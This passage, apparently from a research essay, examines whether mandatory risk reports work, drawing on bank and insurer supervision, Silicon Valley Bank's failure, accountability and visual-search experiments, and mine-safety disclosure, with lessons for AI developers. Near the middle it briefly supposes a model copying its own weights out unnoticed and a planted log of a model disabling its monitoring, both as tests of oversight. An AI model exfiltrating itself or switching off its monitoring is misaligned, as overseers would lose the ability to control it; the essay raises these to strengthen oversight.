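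*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a talk to the oil industry, also warned about agreement. It described a ministry with an extraordinary number of safety committees and a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions. The nuclear process also involved many committees, but its authors did not have to agree, and the final package recorded any disagreements.

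### What inquiries after accidents cannot show

The evidence does not show that red teams and individually signed reports work and that outsourced safety cases don't, partly because accident inquiries, like the commissions on intelligence failures, start from disasters. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the Boeing ruling in a series of rulings that Delaware judges issued after a "corporate trauma".

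Inquiries that examine only accidents can't show whether careless safety cases cause them. Suppose that 80 of 100 aircraft fleets have careless safety cases and 20 have careful ones, and that the quality of the safety case doesn't affect the risk, so every fleet has a 5% chance of a fatal fire. On average, there will be four fires in fleets with careless safety cases and one in a fleet with a careful one. Inquiries will find careless safety cases in 80% of the fires, and most people reading them will conclude that carelessness was the cause. Testing that conclusion requires examining the fleets that never had a fire too, which is what statistical studies of boards and risk oversight try to do with companies.

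Inquiries are much better at explaining how a particular report failed. Haddon-Cave's claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230 is more believable than most claims made in hindsight, because BAE's staff had already listed the hazard. They still needed to finish assessing it, and the ministry needed to act on the result. The equivalent claim about Boeing is weaker, because a quarterly safety report to the directors would have had to come from the same managers who, according to the shareholders, told the directors after a crash that the aircraft was safe.

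Inquiries also do not usually check later whether their remedies worked. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, almost five years after Boeing's board set up its safety committee. One accident does not show that the new reports were useless, since they may have prevented others, but it suggests that a reporting line to directors does not guarantee safe work in the factory.

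For the nuclear assessment, by contrast, there has been no disaster to investigate. Congress asked GAO to describe the process, and GAO did not try to judge whether the directors' conclusions were right. Checking them directly would require exploding a warhead, which the reports are meant to make unnecessary.

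## Supervisors' records of banks' and insurers' risk reports

Unlike warhead assessments, banks' reports about themselves are sometimes tested, because when a bank fails, its supervisor can compare its reports with what happened. Supervisors also keep the letters in which they questioned those reports, but the files are usually secret. Most of what is public comes from American regulators, who announced some of their decisions on banks' plans and published an unusually frank review after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023.

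### Why supervisors make firms write about their own failure

Bank depositors can withdraw most of their money at any time, but the bank has lent or invested much of it for years at a time. An insurer collects premiums now for claims that may arrive decades later. The owners of either business keep the profits when a risky strategy succeeds, but depositors, policyholders or taxpayers bear part of the loss when it fails. Managers therefore have a reason to take more risk than the public would want.

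Supervisors' standard tool is a formula for minimum capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The formula has to suit hundreds of firms, so it misses risks peculiar to one of them, such as a bank's largest depositors all knowing one another. The firm's own staff are better placed to notice these risks, and if they have to write them down, the supervisor can challenge their assessment.

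The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national regulators agree on common standards, introduced the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) for banks in 2004. In this process, a bank lists its material risks, including any that the formula for minimum capital leaves out, estimates the capital it would need to survive them, and compares that with the capital it has. Its supervisor reviews the assessment, usually every year, and can demand extra capital.

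The European Union's equivalent for insurers, the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), has applied since 2016. An insurer must estimate its overall capital needs, show that it will keep meeting the legal minimum, and explain how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind the standard formula. The ORSA is both a recurring report and an event report, because the insurer must repeat the assessment regularly and without delay after any significant change in its risks.

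The firm chooses most of the assumptions in an ICAAP or ORSA, but in a supervisory stress test the supervisor writes the scenario, typically a deep recession with high unemployment and falling house prices. The US Federal Reserve also uses its own models to project large banks' losses, so a bank can't improve its result by choosing more favorable assumptions. But the shared scenario may not be the one that would ruin a particular bank, and banks may learn to predict the results, a possibility economists have investigated.

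A resolution plan, or "living will", begins where the other reports hope never to arrive. The bank explains how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down the rest of the financial system. Large American banks had no such plans in 2008. The Federal Reserve and FDIC, in *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, attributed part of the disruption from Lehman Brothers' collapse to that lack of preparation. (The FDIC, or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, insures deposits and takes over failed banks.)

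### The use test and the reverse stress test

A firm could produce any of these documents and then ignore it, so regulators devised the use test. They first applied it to firms that wanted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which often produced lower figures than the standard formula. To get a model approved, a firm had to show that it also relied on the model to run the business, for instance when it set prices or limits on risk. People who lose money when a model is wrong will presumably try harder to correct it. The ORSA rules similarly require an insurer to take its assessment into account in strategic decisions.

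An examiner can apply the test by picking a recent decision, such as the launch of a new kind of policy, and asking for the papers. The insurer is using its analysis if the directors saw the risk estimate before they approved the launch and the price reflects it, but not if the risk department produced the estimate three weeks later for the yearly filing.

In 2017 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, reviewed insurers' first experiences with the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). It saw good progress overall but wanted boards to take a more active part and insurers to improve their stress tests. These were early assessments, though, and even conscientious insurers were still learning the format.

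The reverse stress test deals with a different weakness. In an ordinary stress test, an analyst chooses a scenario s, calculates the loss L(s) and checks whether it is smaller than the firm's capital K. An analyst who wants a pass can choose a milder s. In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts from failure and looks for plausible scenarios in which

L(s) ≥ K.

The firm then has to judge how likely those scenarios are and what it could do about them. British regulators began requiring this exercise after the 2008 financial crisis. Any firm can fail somehow, so the exercise has no pass mark, and the author gains less from optimism. An evasive author can still choose an absurd cause of failure, such as an asteroid strike, or dismiss a realistic one as implausible.

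### Ten years of trying to add up the risks

All of these reports depend on gathering risk data from across the firm, and the largest banks are bad at it. A global bank may have lent to the same company from offices in a dozen countries, each with its own computer system and its own spelling of the company's name. After the 2008 crisis exposed the problem, the Basel Committee issued principles in January 2013 for collecting and reporting risk data, and expected the most important banks to comply by 2016.

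The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives national supervisors' ratings of 31 of these banks as of June 2022. Only two banks fully complied with every principle, up from none in the previous report in 2020, and no principle had full compliance from all the banks. But most banks scored 3 or 4 out of 4 across the principles, where a 3 means only minor work remains.

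The trend is more worrying than the count. Average scores had generally risen since 2017, but between 2019 and 2022 they fell for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of risk reports. One bank dropped to the lowest possible score on governance. The Committee suggested that some supervisors had started checking more closely, for example through on-site inspections, and that the pandemic had exposed weaknesses. If so, some earlier scores were too generous, which casts doubt on ratings based on lighter checks.

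Old computer systems caused much of the delay, and so did a lack of interest. The Committee described banks' programmes as often "underfunded, limited in scope and lacking sufficient attention" from directors and senior managers. It had published six progress reports since 2013, and it repeated their recommendations because they still applied. Those reports kept the subject on regulators' agenda for a decade, but the work remained unfinished. In some countries the principles weren't binding.

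The Committee now urged supervisors to consider extra capital requirements, limits on payments to shareholders, and fines. It also wanted more "fire drills", in which a bank has to produce particular figures at short notice. These are much harder to fake than a written description of the data systems, which a bank can spend months polishing. A bank whose systems don't work can't calculate its total exposure to one client overnight.

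### What Silicon Valley Bank's own tests showed

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised. SVB put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of deposits were uninsured at the end of that year, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Yet SVB looked strong by the usual measure, with a main capital ratio of 12% against an average of 10% for comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

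On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank's managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and California's regulator closed the bank that morning. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review based on internal documents that outsiders almost never see.

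SVB had been running internal liquidity stress tests to check whether it could survive a run. Such a test estimates how much money would leave a bank over a period of trouble, such as 30 or 90 days, and compares that with the cash the bank could raise in time. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* recounts that examiners reviewed SVB's tests in late 2021 and found them too lenient. SVB had borrowed assumptions from banks that weren't comparable and had assumed that trouble would build gradually. The examiners issued six findings, which are formal demands for correction.

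SVB built a stricter test and repeatedly failed it from July 2022 onward. The 30-day shortfall was roughly $18 billion at the end of August, and the 90-day shortfall was roughly $23 billion at the end of September. Up to this point the reporting had worked quite well. A supervisor had rejected an overly optimistic analysis, and the bank's replacement had revealed a serious weakness more than six months before the bank failed.

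SVB's managers responded partly by borrowing more and arranging new sources of cash, though they had not finished by March 2023. In October 2022 they also changed the test's assumptions about clients' unused credit lines and about cash needs during the day, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. Cuts of that size would have reduced August's shortfall from $18 billion to $5 billion without adding any cash. The Federal Reserve could not establish what the managers had intended. Its supervisors knew of the changes and planned to evaluate them in 2023.

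Early in 2023, reviewers doubted Silicon Valley Bank's assumption that much of the money would leave only after the first month. A worst-case calculation moved another $27 billion of withdrawals into the first 30 days. Even this stricter test was far too mild, as depositors withdrew $40 billion in one day.

### How a bank can reduce its risk on paper

Silicon Valley Bank used two measures of interest-rate risk. One projected its interest income, generally over the next year. The other, the economic value of equity, is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes, and it better captures long-term damage from rate changes.

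The second measure depends heavily on how long depositors will stay. For example, a hypothetical bank owns $100 of bonds with a duration of six years, so they lose about 6% of their value if interest rates rise by one percentage point. It owes $90 in deposits, so its equity is $10. Deposits that pay low interest become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, and the benefit is larger the longer customers stay.

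| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of bonds | Fall in present value of deposits | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $6.00 | $1.80 | $4.20 |
| 4 years | $6.00 | $3.60 | $2.40 |

If the bank's internal limit is a fall of $3, it has moved from breaching the limit to complying with it by changing its assumptions about its customers.

SVB had breached its own limits on this measure on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, based on a study by a consultant and its own staff. The Federal Reserve considered the study poorly supported. The breach stopped temporarily, then returned as rates kept rising. Meanwhile, SVB was removing its hedges against higher rates because its income projections suggested that lower rates were the danger.

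SVB's directors had included only the income measure in their statement of how much risk they would accept. Reports of the breaches went to the board's risk committee, but the review found no evidence that the full board knew. SVB would arguably have passed a use test on the income measure, since it did use it to make decisions, but that was the misleading measure. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measure of risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict much the same neglect under that arrangement.

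Text repeated from one report to the next is an easily checked sign that reporting has become a ritual, but this check would have missed the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, whose tests changed a good deal in 2022. Its managers responded to a bad result by changing how they calculated it. A reader comparing two consecutive reports would have needed to know whether the bank had changed or only its assumptions, and could have found out by also asking for the new figures under the old assumptions.

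### Why the supervisors' knowledge did not become action

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about triple the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. The total is less informative than it seems. Going by the titles in the Federal Reserve's list, at least 13 findings concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, six concerned liquidity, and only one, from November 2022, concerned interest-rate risk. Examiners had noticed the breaches of SVB's limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but had raised their concerns only in informal advice. The board often treated findings as "a compliance exercise".

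The supervisors had several reasons to wait, most of them understandable on their own. In 2021, because SVB had grown, its supervision passed from a team of about eight people, who treated it as a regional bank, to a new team of 20. The new team inherited satisfactory ratings and doubted that it could reasonably downgrade the bank a few months later. The bank's profits were also good. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one.

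The wording also did some harm. Both SVB and its supervisors called the 30-day shortfall "operational", meaning roughly that the bank owned enough assets but had not yet arranged to turn them into cash. The reviewers concluded that the shortfall breached the liquidity regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action. On 9 March, SVB had the bonds but could not raise cash against them quickly enough.

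The supervisors were planning several stronger measures. They had postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk to the third quarter of 2023 so that they could look at governance and liquidity first, and SVB's first supervisory stress test was due in 2024. They had also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement. The draft that the review cites is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

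Others at the Federal Reserve had also noticed the danger. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that an internal report mentioned the breach of SVB's limits in late 2021, and that a special report in June 2022 listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital. The reviewers could not tell whether this work had influenced SVB's supervisors. Staff in Washington assessed the San Francisco office's supervision each year and had rated it "Strong" or "Effective" every year since 2019. In 2022 they credited the SVB team with "superior ability".

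The Federal Reserve was investigating itself in this review, and Michael Barr, who led it, had taken office in July 2022, after the policy changes that it criticises. But other investigators reached similar conclusions. The central bank's inspector general found that supervision had not evolved with SVB's growth (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), and GAO found that supervision "lacked urgency", as JD Supra reported. It is much less certain that faster action would have saved the bank. The reviewers thought that better preparations for emergency borrowing probably would not have prevented the failure, though they might have made it more orderly.

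### What happened when regulators rejected living wills

The record on living wills is more favourable, because regulators sent the plans back until the banks changed. The first group of banks filed plans in July 2012, and regulators responded with guidance on the main obstacles to an orderly bankruptcy. The second round of plans, in October 2013, still made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave in a crisis. The banks had also failed to make, or sometimes even identify, the changes they needed. The FDIC's board found all eleven of these plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding, and the law provides for penalties only when both agencies make it jointly.

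On 13 April 2016, after a third round of plans, the Federal Reserve and FDIC jointly found that the resolution plans of five of the eight largest domestic banks were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy (*Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). The five were Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank faced the formal process that follows a joint finding. Neither agency rejected Citigroup's plan.

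The five banks had until 1 October to correct the deficiencies. If a bank failed, the agencies could impose tighter capital or liquidity requirements or restrict its growth, and after two more years they could order it to sell parts of its business. Four banks met the deadline. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), Wells Fargo corrected only one of its three deficiencies, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. The agencies threatened to cap some of its assets if its next attempt also failed.

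Wells Fargo submitted a revised plan in March 2017. The Federal Reserve and FDIC lifted the restrictions on 24 April, a little over four months after they began (*Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). In a statement carried by HousingWire, the bank said that feedback on its 2015 plan had led it to create a dedicated programme office, which is fairly direct evidence that a reporting duty created jobs. In December, Wells Fargo (2017) announced that the agencies had found no deficiencies in its next plan.

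JPMorgan Chase's *2017 Resolution Plan Public Filing* (2017) lists changes the bank had made since 2015. Several were additional documents, including "playbooks" for governance, for selling businesses and for bankruptcy. Others changed the bank's structure and funding. JPMorgan created an intermediate holding company with no debts to outsiders, placed money there or directly in its main subsidiaries, and signed a secured agreement to support them. This was meant to ensure that only the parent would go bankrupt, while the subsidiaries that hold deposits and make payments would have enough money to keep running. JPMorgan also simplified the ownership and funding of a British subsidiary.

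JPMorgan was trying to persuade its regulators, so its list of changes is not a neutral account. But the bank did legally create a new holding company, which was the kind of change the agencies had asked for. The agencies wanted banks to "consider resolvability as part of day-to-day decisionmaking", which amounts to a use test for living wills. The largest banks probably would not have made all these changes in 2016 without the rejection.

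The agencies also kept raising their demands. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb told clients that the agencies were moving towards plans a bank could carry out almost step by step. Rising standards make it harder to resubmit last year's text, though they also encourage banks to write for the examiner. Yearly filing may even have been too frequent. Regulators took ten months to comment on the 2013 plans and nine on the 2015 plans, which left banks little time to absorb the comments before the next filing. GAO recommended a longer cycle, according to *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*, and in 2019 the agencies gave the largest banks two years between plans.

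Nobody knows whether the improved plans would work, because none of the eight banks has failed since. The closest tests are discouraging. SVB had a resolution plan dated 2022, but when it failed, the government still had to guarantee deposits above the usual $250,000 limit. Credit Suisse, which had also filed American living wills, collapsed the same month, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to a rival instead of carrying out its resolution plan. Regulators apparently find it easier to make banks plan for an orderly failure than to rely on those plans when a bank fails.

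Supervisors had less to decide at each step when enforcing living wills than when acting on their findings about SVB. After regulators jointly rejected a living will, the bank faced a public deadline and a known series of penalties. SVB's supervisors had to reach a new consensus on each step, confidentially, while the bank was still profitable.

### How much carries over to AI developers

Bank supervisors have long records of defaults and withdrawals, but these did not prepare them for the run on Silicon Valley Bank. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, customers withdrew about $19 billion over 16 days, less than half of what Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew in one day. An AI developer estimating the chance that a model escapes its control has no comparable record, so more of the estimate depends on assumptions that the author can adjust.

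Adjustments to AI developers' tests would also be harder to spot than adjustments to banks' tests. When SVB changed its liquidity test, supervisors could see the effect in billions of dollars, a unit everyone agrees on. A developer might change the questions in a test for dangerous capabilities, the tools the model can use or the score that counts as alarming. Readers would struggle to tell how much of an improved result came from the model and how much from the test. Running the old and new versions side by side for at least one report would help, although old tests become useless once models pass them easily.

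The agencies that receive reports under the two American state laws are also weaker than bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve had 20 people assigned to SVB, with a right to internal documents and regular meetings with management, and still acted too slowly. California's disaster agency has no such team, and outside evaluators have only just begun to work inside AI companies. Neither state's law lets the recipient of a quarterly summary restrict a developer's growth or stop it from using a model. A fine of $1 million would also worry a large company much less than the ban on acquisitions that Wells Fargo faced.

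Some of the methods need neither loss data nor new powers. A developer could run a reverse stress test by supposing that one of its models had been copying its own weights to an outside computer unnoticed for a month, then working out which controls must have failed. The use test is simpler. A reader with access to the company's files could check whether staff finished the risk assessment before or after someone approved the most recent decision to give AI agents wider permissions.

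## Experiments and statistical comparisons of organisations that report

Nobody can observe whether Silicon Valley Bank would have failed sooner without its liquidity tests. To find out what a reporting duty changes, researchers need to compare either people assigned at random to different conditions or organisations that a law happens to treat differently. Researchers don't seem to have made such a comparison for reports on catastrophic risk. The nearest studies concern students, baggage screeners, mine owners and banks, and some resemble an AI developer's situation much more closely than others.

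### When having to justify a judgement improves it

Anticipation is the easiest to test of the four ways a report can move attention, because researchers can create it by telling people to expect questions. In a typical experiment, everyone judges the same evidence, but a randomly chosen half know they will have to justify their judgement to another person. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the large literature on these experiments in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. Accountability reduced bias in some experiments, made no difference in others and increased bias in the rest. An average effect size would therefore mean little, and the useful results are those that show when each outcome occurs.

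One condition is whether people know what their audience thinks. If they do, it is easiest to agree, so an author who knows that the reader hopes for reassurance will presumably provide it. If they don't, they have to imagine several possible objections and check their reasoning against each, which tends to improve it.

People tend to think more carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it. Those who learn this afterwards put their effort into defending what they have already decided. A quarterly report mostly describes decisions that staff have already made, so it could easily lead them to defend those decisions. But a fixed schedule also tells staff before their next decision that they will have to explain it, which is an advantage over an unexpected investigation.

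It also matters whether the audience judges the process or the outcome. In the experiments, people who expected to explain how they reached a judgement generally weighed evidence more evenly than people who expected to be judged only on the result. For catastrophic risk, a reader can judge little except the process. But *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how organisations evaluate employees, notes blind spots in the research that favours process. One danger is that people will follow an approved procedure that no longer serves its purpose, which is Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends.

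Even under good conditions, more effort does not guarantee a better answer. Lerner and Tetlock also discuss experiments in which people who had to justify a prediction gave more weight to every detail, including irrelevant ones. This would help explain why anxious authors fill reports with trivia.

*Do the Right Thing* studied accountability among professionals rather than students. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about the text of an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was socially acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, and not always the most accurate information. The setting was artificial, and advertising copy is a very different subject from biological weapons. But these participants knew their audience, as the author of a company's risk report does. That author answers to a regulator and also to managers,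 and usually knows what the managers hope to see in it.

Another weakness of most of the laboratory work is that participants justify themselves only once, to a stranger. Such experiments can show that expecting to justify oneself has an effect, but they can't show whether the effect lasts over many reports, particularly if nobody replied to the earlier ones.

### Searching for something that is almost never there

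An analyst who looks every quarter for signs of a coming catastrophe will nearly always find none. Psychologists have studied a much simpler version of this problem, in which people look for objects in pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target was present. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, their miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

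Detection rates are worse for very rare objects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do it too quickly, so many misses are slips of the hand. They found it easy to reduce such misses by letting people correct their last answer. Later experimenters have had more trouble getting rid of the effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list methods that failed, including forcing people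 to wait before answering, showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at, and splitting the picture in two.

Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the majority of the rare-target effect. The evidence depends on people's own reports of their thoughts, and the researchers could not randomly assign mind wandering.

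The most promising remedy is to plant targets. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search displays, 10% of which contained a target. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback on whether the students had missed anything. But when the students had to look for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets, so planting guns in the pictures would probably not help anyone find bombs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did no better than having two people screen every image.

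Many countries do something similar at airports, where software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. An AI developer could plant a fabricated log in which a model switches off its own monitoring, then see whether anybody mentions it in the draft of the next risk report. This would be a good test of whether the company gathers evidence properly. Going by the experiments, though, staff would mainly get better at noticing logs like it.

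The analogy with risk analysis is loose. The students knew exactly what a T looked like and took about three seconds to decide that a display was empty. A risk analyst has weeks, and colleagues who can object, so haste should matter less. However, the analyst doesn't know what the target looks like, and the experiments didn't test that problem. If worrying evidence turns up in one quarterly report in a hundred, an author would also write reports for 25 years, on average, before seeing any, and no experiment has tested targets that infrequent. The link between monotony and inattention is the finding most likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on knowing what the target looks like.

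*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested how well people find targets that earn them different amounts of money. Unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but a target's frequency still affected detection more than its value did.

### Mine owners who had to repeat public information

The best field evidence comes from American mines. Mine operators have to report safety information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which publishes it on its website. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, mainly a response to the financial crisis, also required mine owners that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares to the public, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists what must go into the periodic reports: specified violations, orders and citations, the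 related penalties and lawsuits, and deaths. Owners must also file a separate event report when they receive certain orders, such as one warning of imminent danger.

Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) saw that this rule was close to a natural experiment. It required no new facts about safety, so any effect had to come from the new place in which the facts appeared. They compared mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered owners with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC, before and after the rule. The estimate is

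(change at mines under the rule) − (change at other mines).

The second term removes the effect of changes common to all mines, such as new machinery or a fall in the coal price. Suppose injuries fell from 100 to 78 a year at mines under the rule and from 100 to 90 at the others. Without the rule, injuries in the first group would presumably also have fallen to 90, so the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of about 13%, from 90 to 78.

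Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the researchers found a 13% decrease in injuries. Safety citations fell by about 11%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* specifies that this figure is for citations per hour of inspection, so the fall doesn't simply mean that inspectors came less often. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which makes the other results more believable, because real safety work takes up miners' time and a change in paperwork mostly wouldn't.

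The SEC does not require mine owners to disclose nonfatal injuries in their filings. An owner who cared only about how the filing looked could have contested citations and ignored these injuries, roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. The fall in injuries suggests that many owners did not do this. It might partly reflect less complete reporting to MSHA, but owners had a stronger reason to hide citations than injuries.

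The effect is large for a rule that only moved information from one place to another. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) looked at coal mines that had received a "flagrant" violation, which carries a penalty of up to $220,000. Injuries at those mines fell by 20% and productivity by 6%. The injury figure is not strictly comparable with the one for disclosure, because it covers mines that inspectors had just punished, while the disclosure figure covers all mines under a general rule. Still, disclosure seems to have achieved a good part of the reduction in injuries that heavy fines achieved, with a smaller loss of productivity.

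The main weakness is the comparison group, which includes many mines owned by private companies. Public and private companies differ in many ways besides where they publish their safety records. Gilje and Wittry, who study ownership and workplace safety, call the differences in their incentives and access to finance extremely large. The estimate is still unbiased if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the rule, but they might not have. In April 2010, three months before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates at mines in the same state fall by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster. The comparison removes this effect only if public and private owners reacted equally. Upper Big Branch belonged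 to a publicly traded company, so other public companies may have reacted more than private ones.

### Why the mine owners responded

Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett think the rule worked through investors, who read SEC filings and seldom look at MSHA's website. When companies disclosed an imminent danger order in an SEC filing, the median fall in share price was 1.4 percentage points greater than when the order appeared only on the website. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much after SEC disclosures.

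*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* disputes that explanation. It found that investors didn't react to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures, and found only mixed evidence that they reacted to deaths in mines.

The two results can both be true, because imminent danger orders go into event reports and the null result concerns periodic ones. Investors may notice a sudden filing about one dangerous mine but skip a table of citations at the back of a quarterly report. If so, the clearest evidence for the investor explanation comes from the rule's event reports rather than its recurring ones. Since both requirements began together, the study can't show how much of the 13% came from each.

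Another possible explanation, which neither study seems to have tested, is that preparing the reports drew executives' attention to the citations, even if no investor read them. A company's chief executive and finance chief have to certify its quarterly and annual reports, so somebody at head office had to collect every mine's citations in a document that those two would sign. This explanation fits Ocasio's theory well, and it would account for how injuries could fall without any reaction in the share price.

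The implications for AI developers depend on which explanation is right. If mine owners acted because investors might sell, the result is weak evidence about the effect of California's quarterly summaries, which investors never see. If they acted because the report had to go through the chief executive, the result suggests that any report a senior person must sign could have a similar effect, even if it is confidential, though SB 53 does not require such a signature on its summaries.

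Broader studies found similar results to the mine study but are harder to interpret. Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2021) compared companies around the world before and after their countries made environmental, social and governance reporting mandatory, and found that harmful incidents became less likely afterwards. But governments that introduce reporting laws are quite likely to tighten other rules at about the same time, and these researchers had no equivalent of the MSHA website to show that the facts had already been public.

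### Banks whose risk managers had more power

A reporting duty may matter less than the standing of the people who write the report. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure that standing at 72 large American banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they gathered six facts from the banks' public filings:

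- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, an official in charge of risk across the whole company;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

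A standard statistical method combined these items into one index. The last two cover board oversight, the kind of regular attention that Boeing's directors had not given to aircraft safety.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average across the whole sample was 4.7%. Banks with a higher index before the crisis had smaller falls in 2007 and 2008. An index one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between two banks, went with falls about 11% smaller, fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference went with falls between 5% and 13% smaller, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would bring the average fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

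The causal evidence is weaker than in the mine study because each bank chose how strong to make its risk department, whereas a law requiring only some banks to strengthen theirs would have allowed a fairer comparison. A cautious bank might both make cautious loans and pay its risk officer well, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this by looking at banks that had done badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. These banks had lower scores in later years and did not raise them faster than other banks. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed, which makes it less convincing that strong risk departments cause cautious lending.

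Ellul and Yerramilli then compared each bank with itself in other years, to rule out permanent differences in culture, and the link with smaller losses remained. This comparison cannot rule out changes over time. For example, a bank with a new and more careful chief executive could sell its risky assets and promote its risk officer in the same year. After further tests, they concluded that such changes could not be the whole explanation, though they say it is very difficult to separate the effects of these changes from those of risk management. They also advise caution in interpreting the crisis-year figures. One result, that high-scoring banks held fewer risky mortgage securities, disappeared once they allowed for the way such holdings rise with a bank's size.

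One item on the index is whether a bank had a chief risk officer. In 1994, 40% of these banks had one, and by 2008, the year of the crisis, all of them did, so merely having one no longer distinguished careful banks from careless ones. The officer's rank and pay could still do so, since in 2009 fewer than half of the banks had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. This fits Ocasio's distinction between people who take part in a procedure and people with the influence to shape decisions.

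The index does not measure reporting itself, so the study supports a duty to report only indirectly, by suggesting that a report's author is more useful if they have power.

### How the Federal Reserve's stress tests became predictable

A procedure that works well at first may become less effective over time. The Federal Reserve published the results of its first stress test of the largest American banks in May 2009, during the financial crisis. An early study found that investors learned something new from the results about the banks that turned out to need more capital. The tests later became annual.

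Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, followed the 18 banks that took part in every published round up to 2014. They checked how well one year's projected losses matched the next year's, using correlations, where 1 means that a reader could predict the second set perfectly from the first. In dollars, the correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014. Those figures flatter the case somewhat, because a huge bank has larger losses than a small one every year. Losses as a percentage of each bank's loans are a fairer test, and they too became more predictable:

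| Type of loan | 2012 to 2013 | 2013 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| All loans, without one extreme value | 0.84 | 0.90 |

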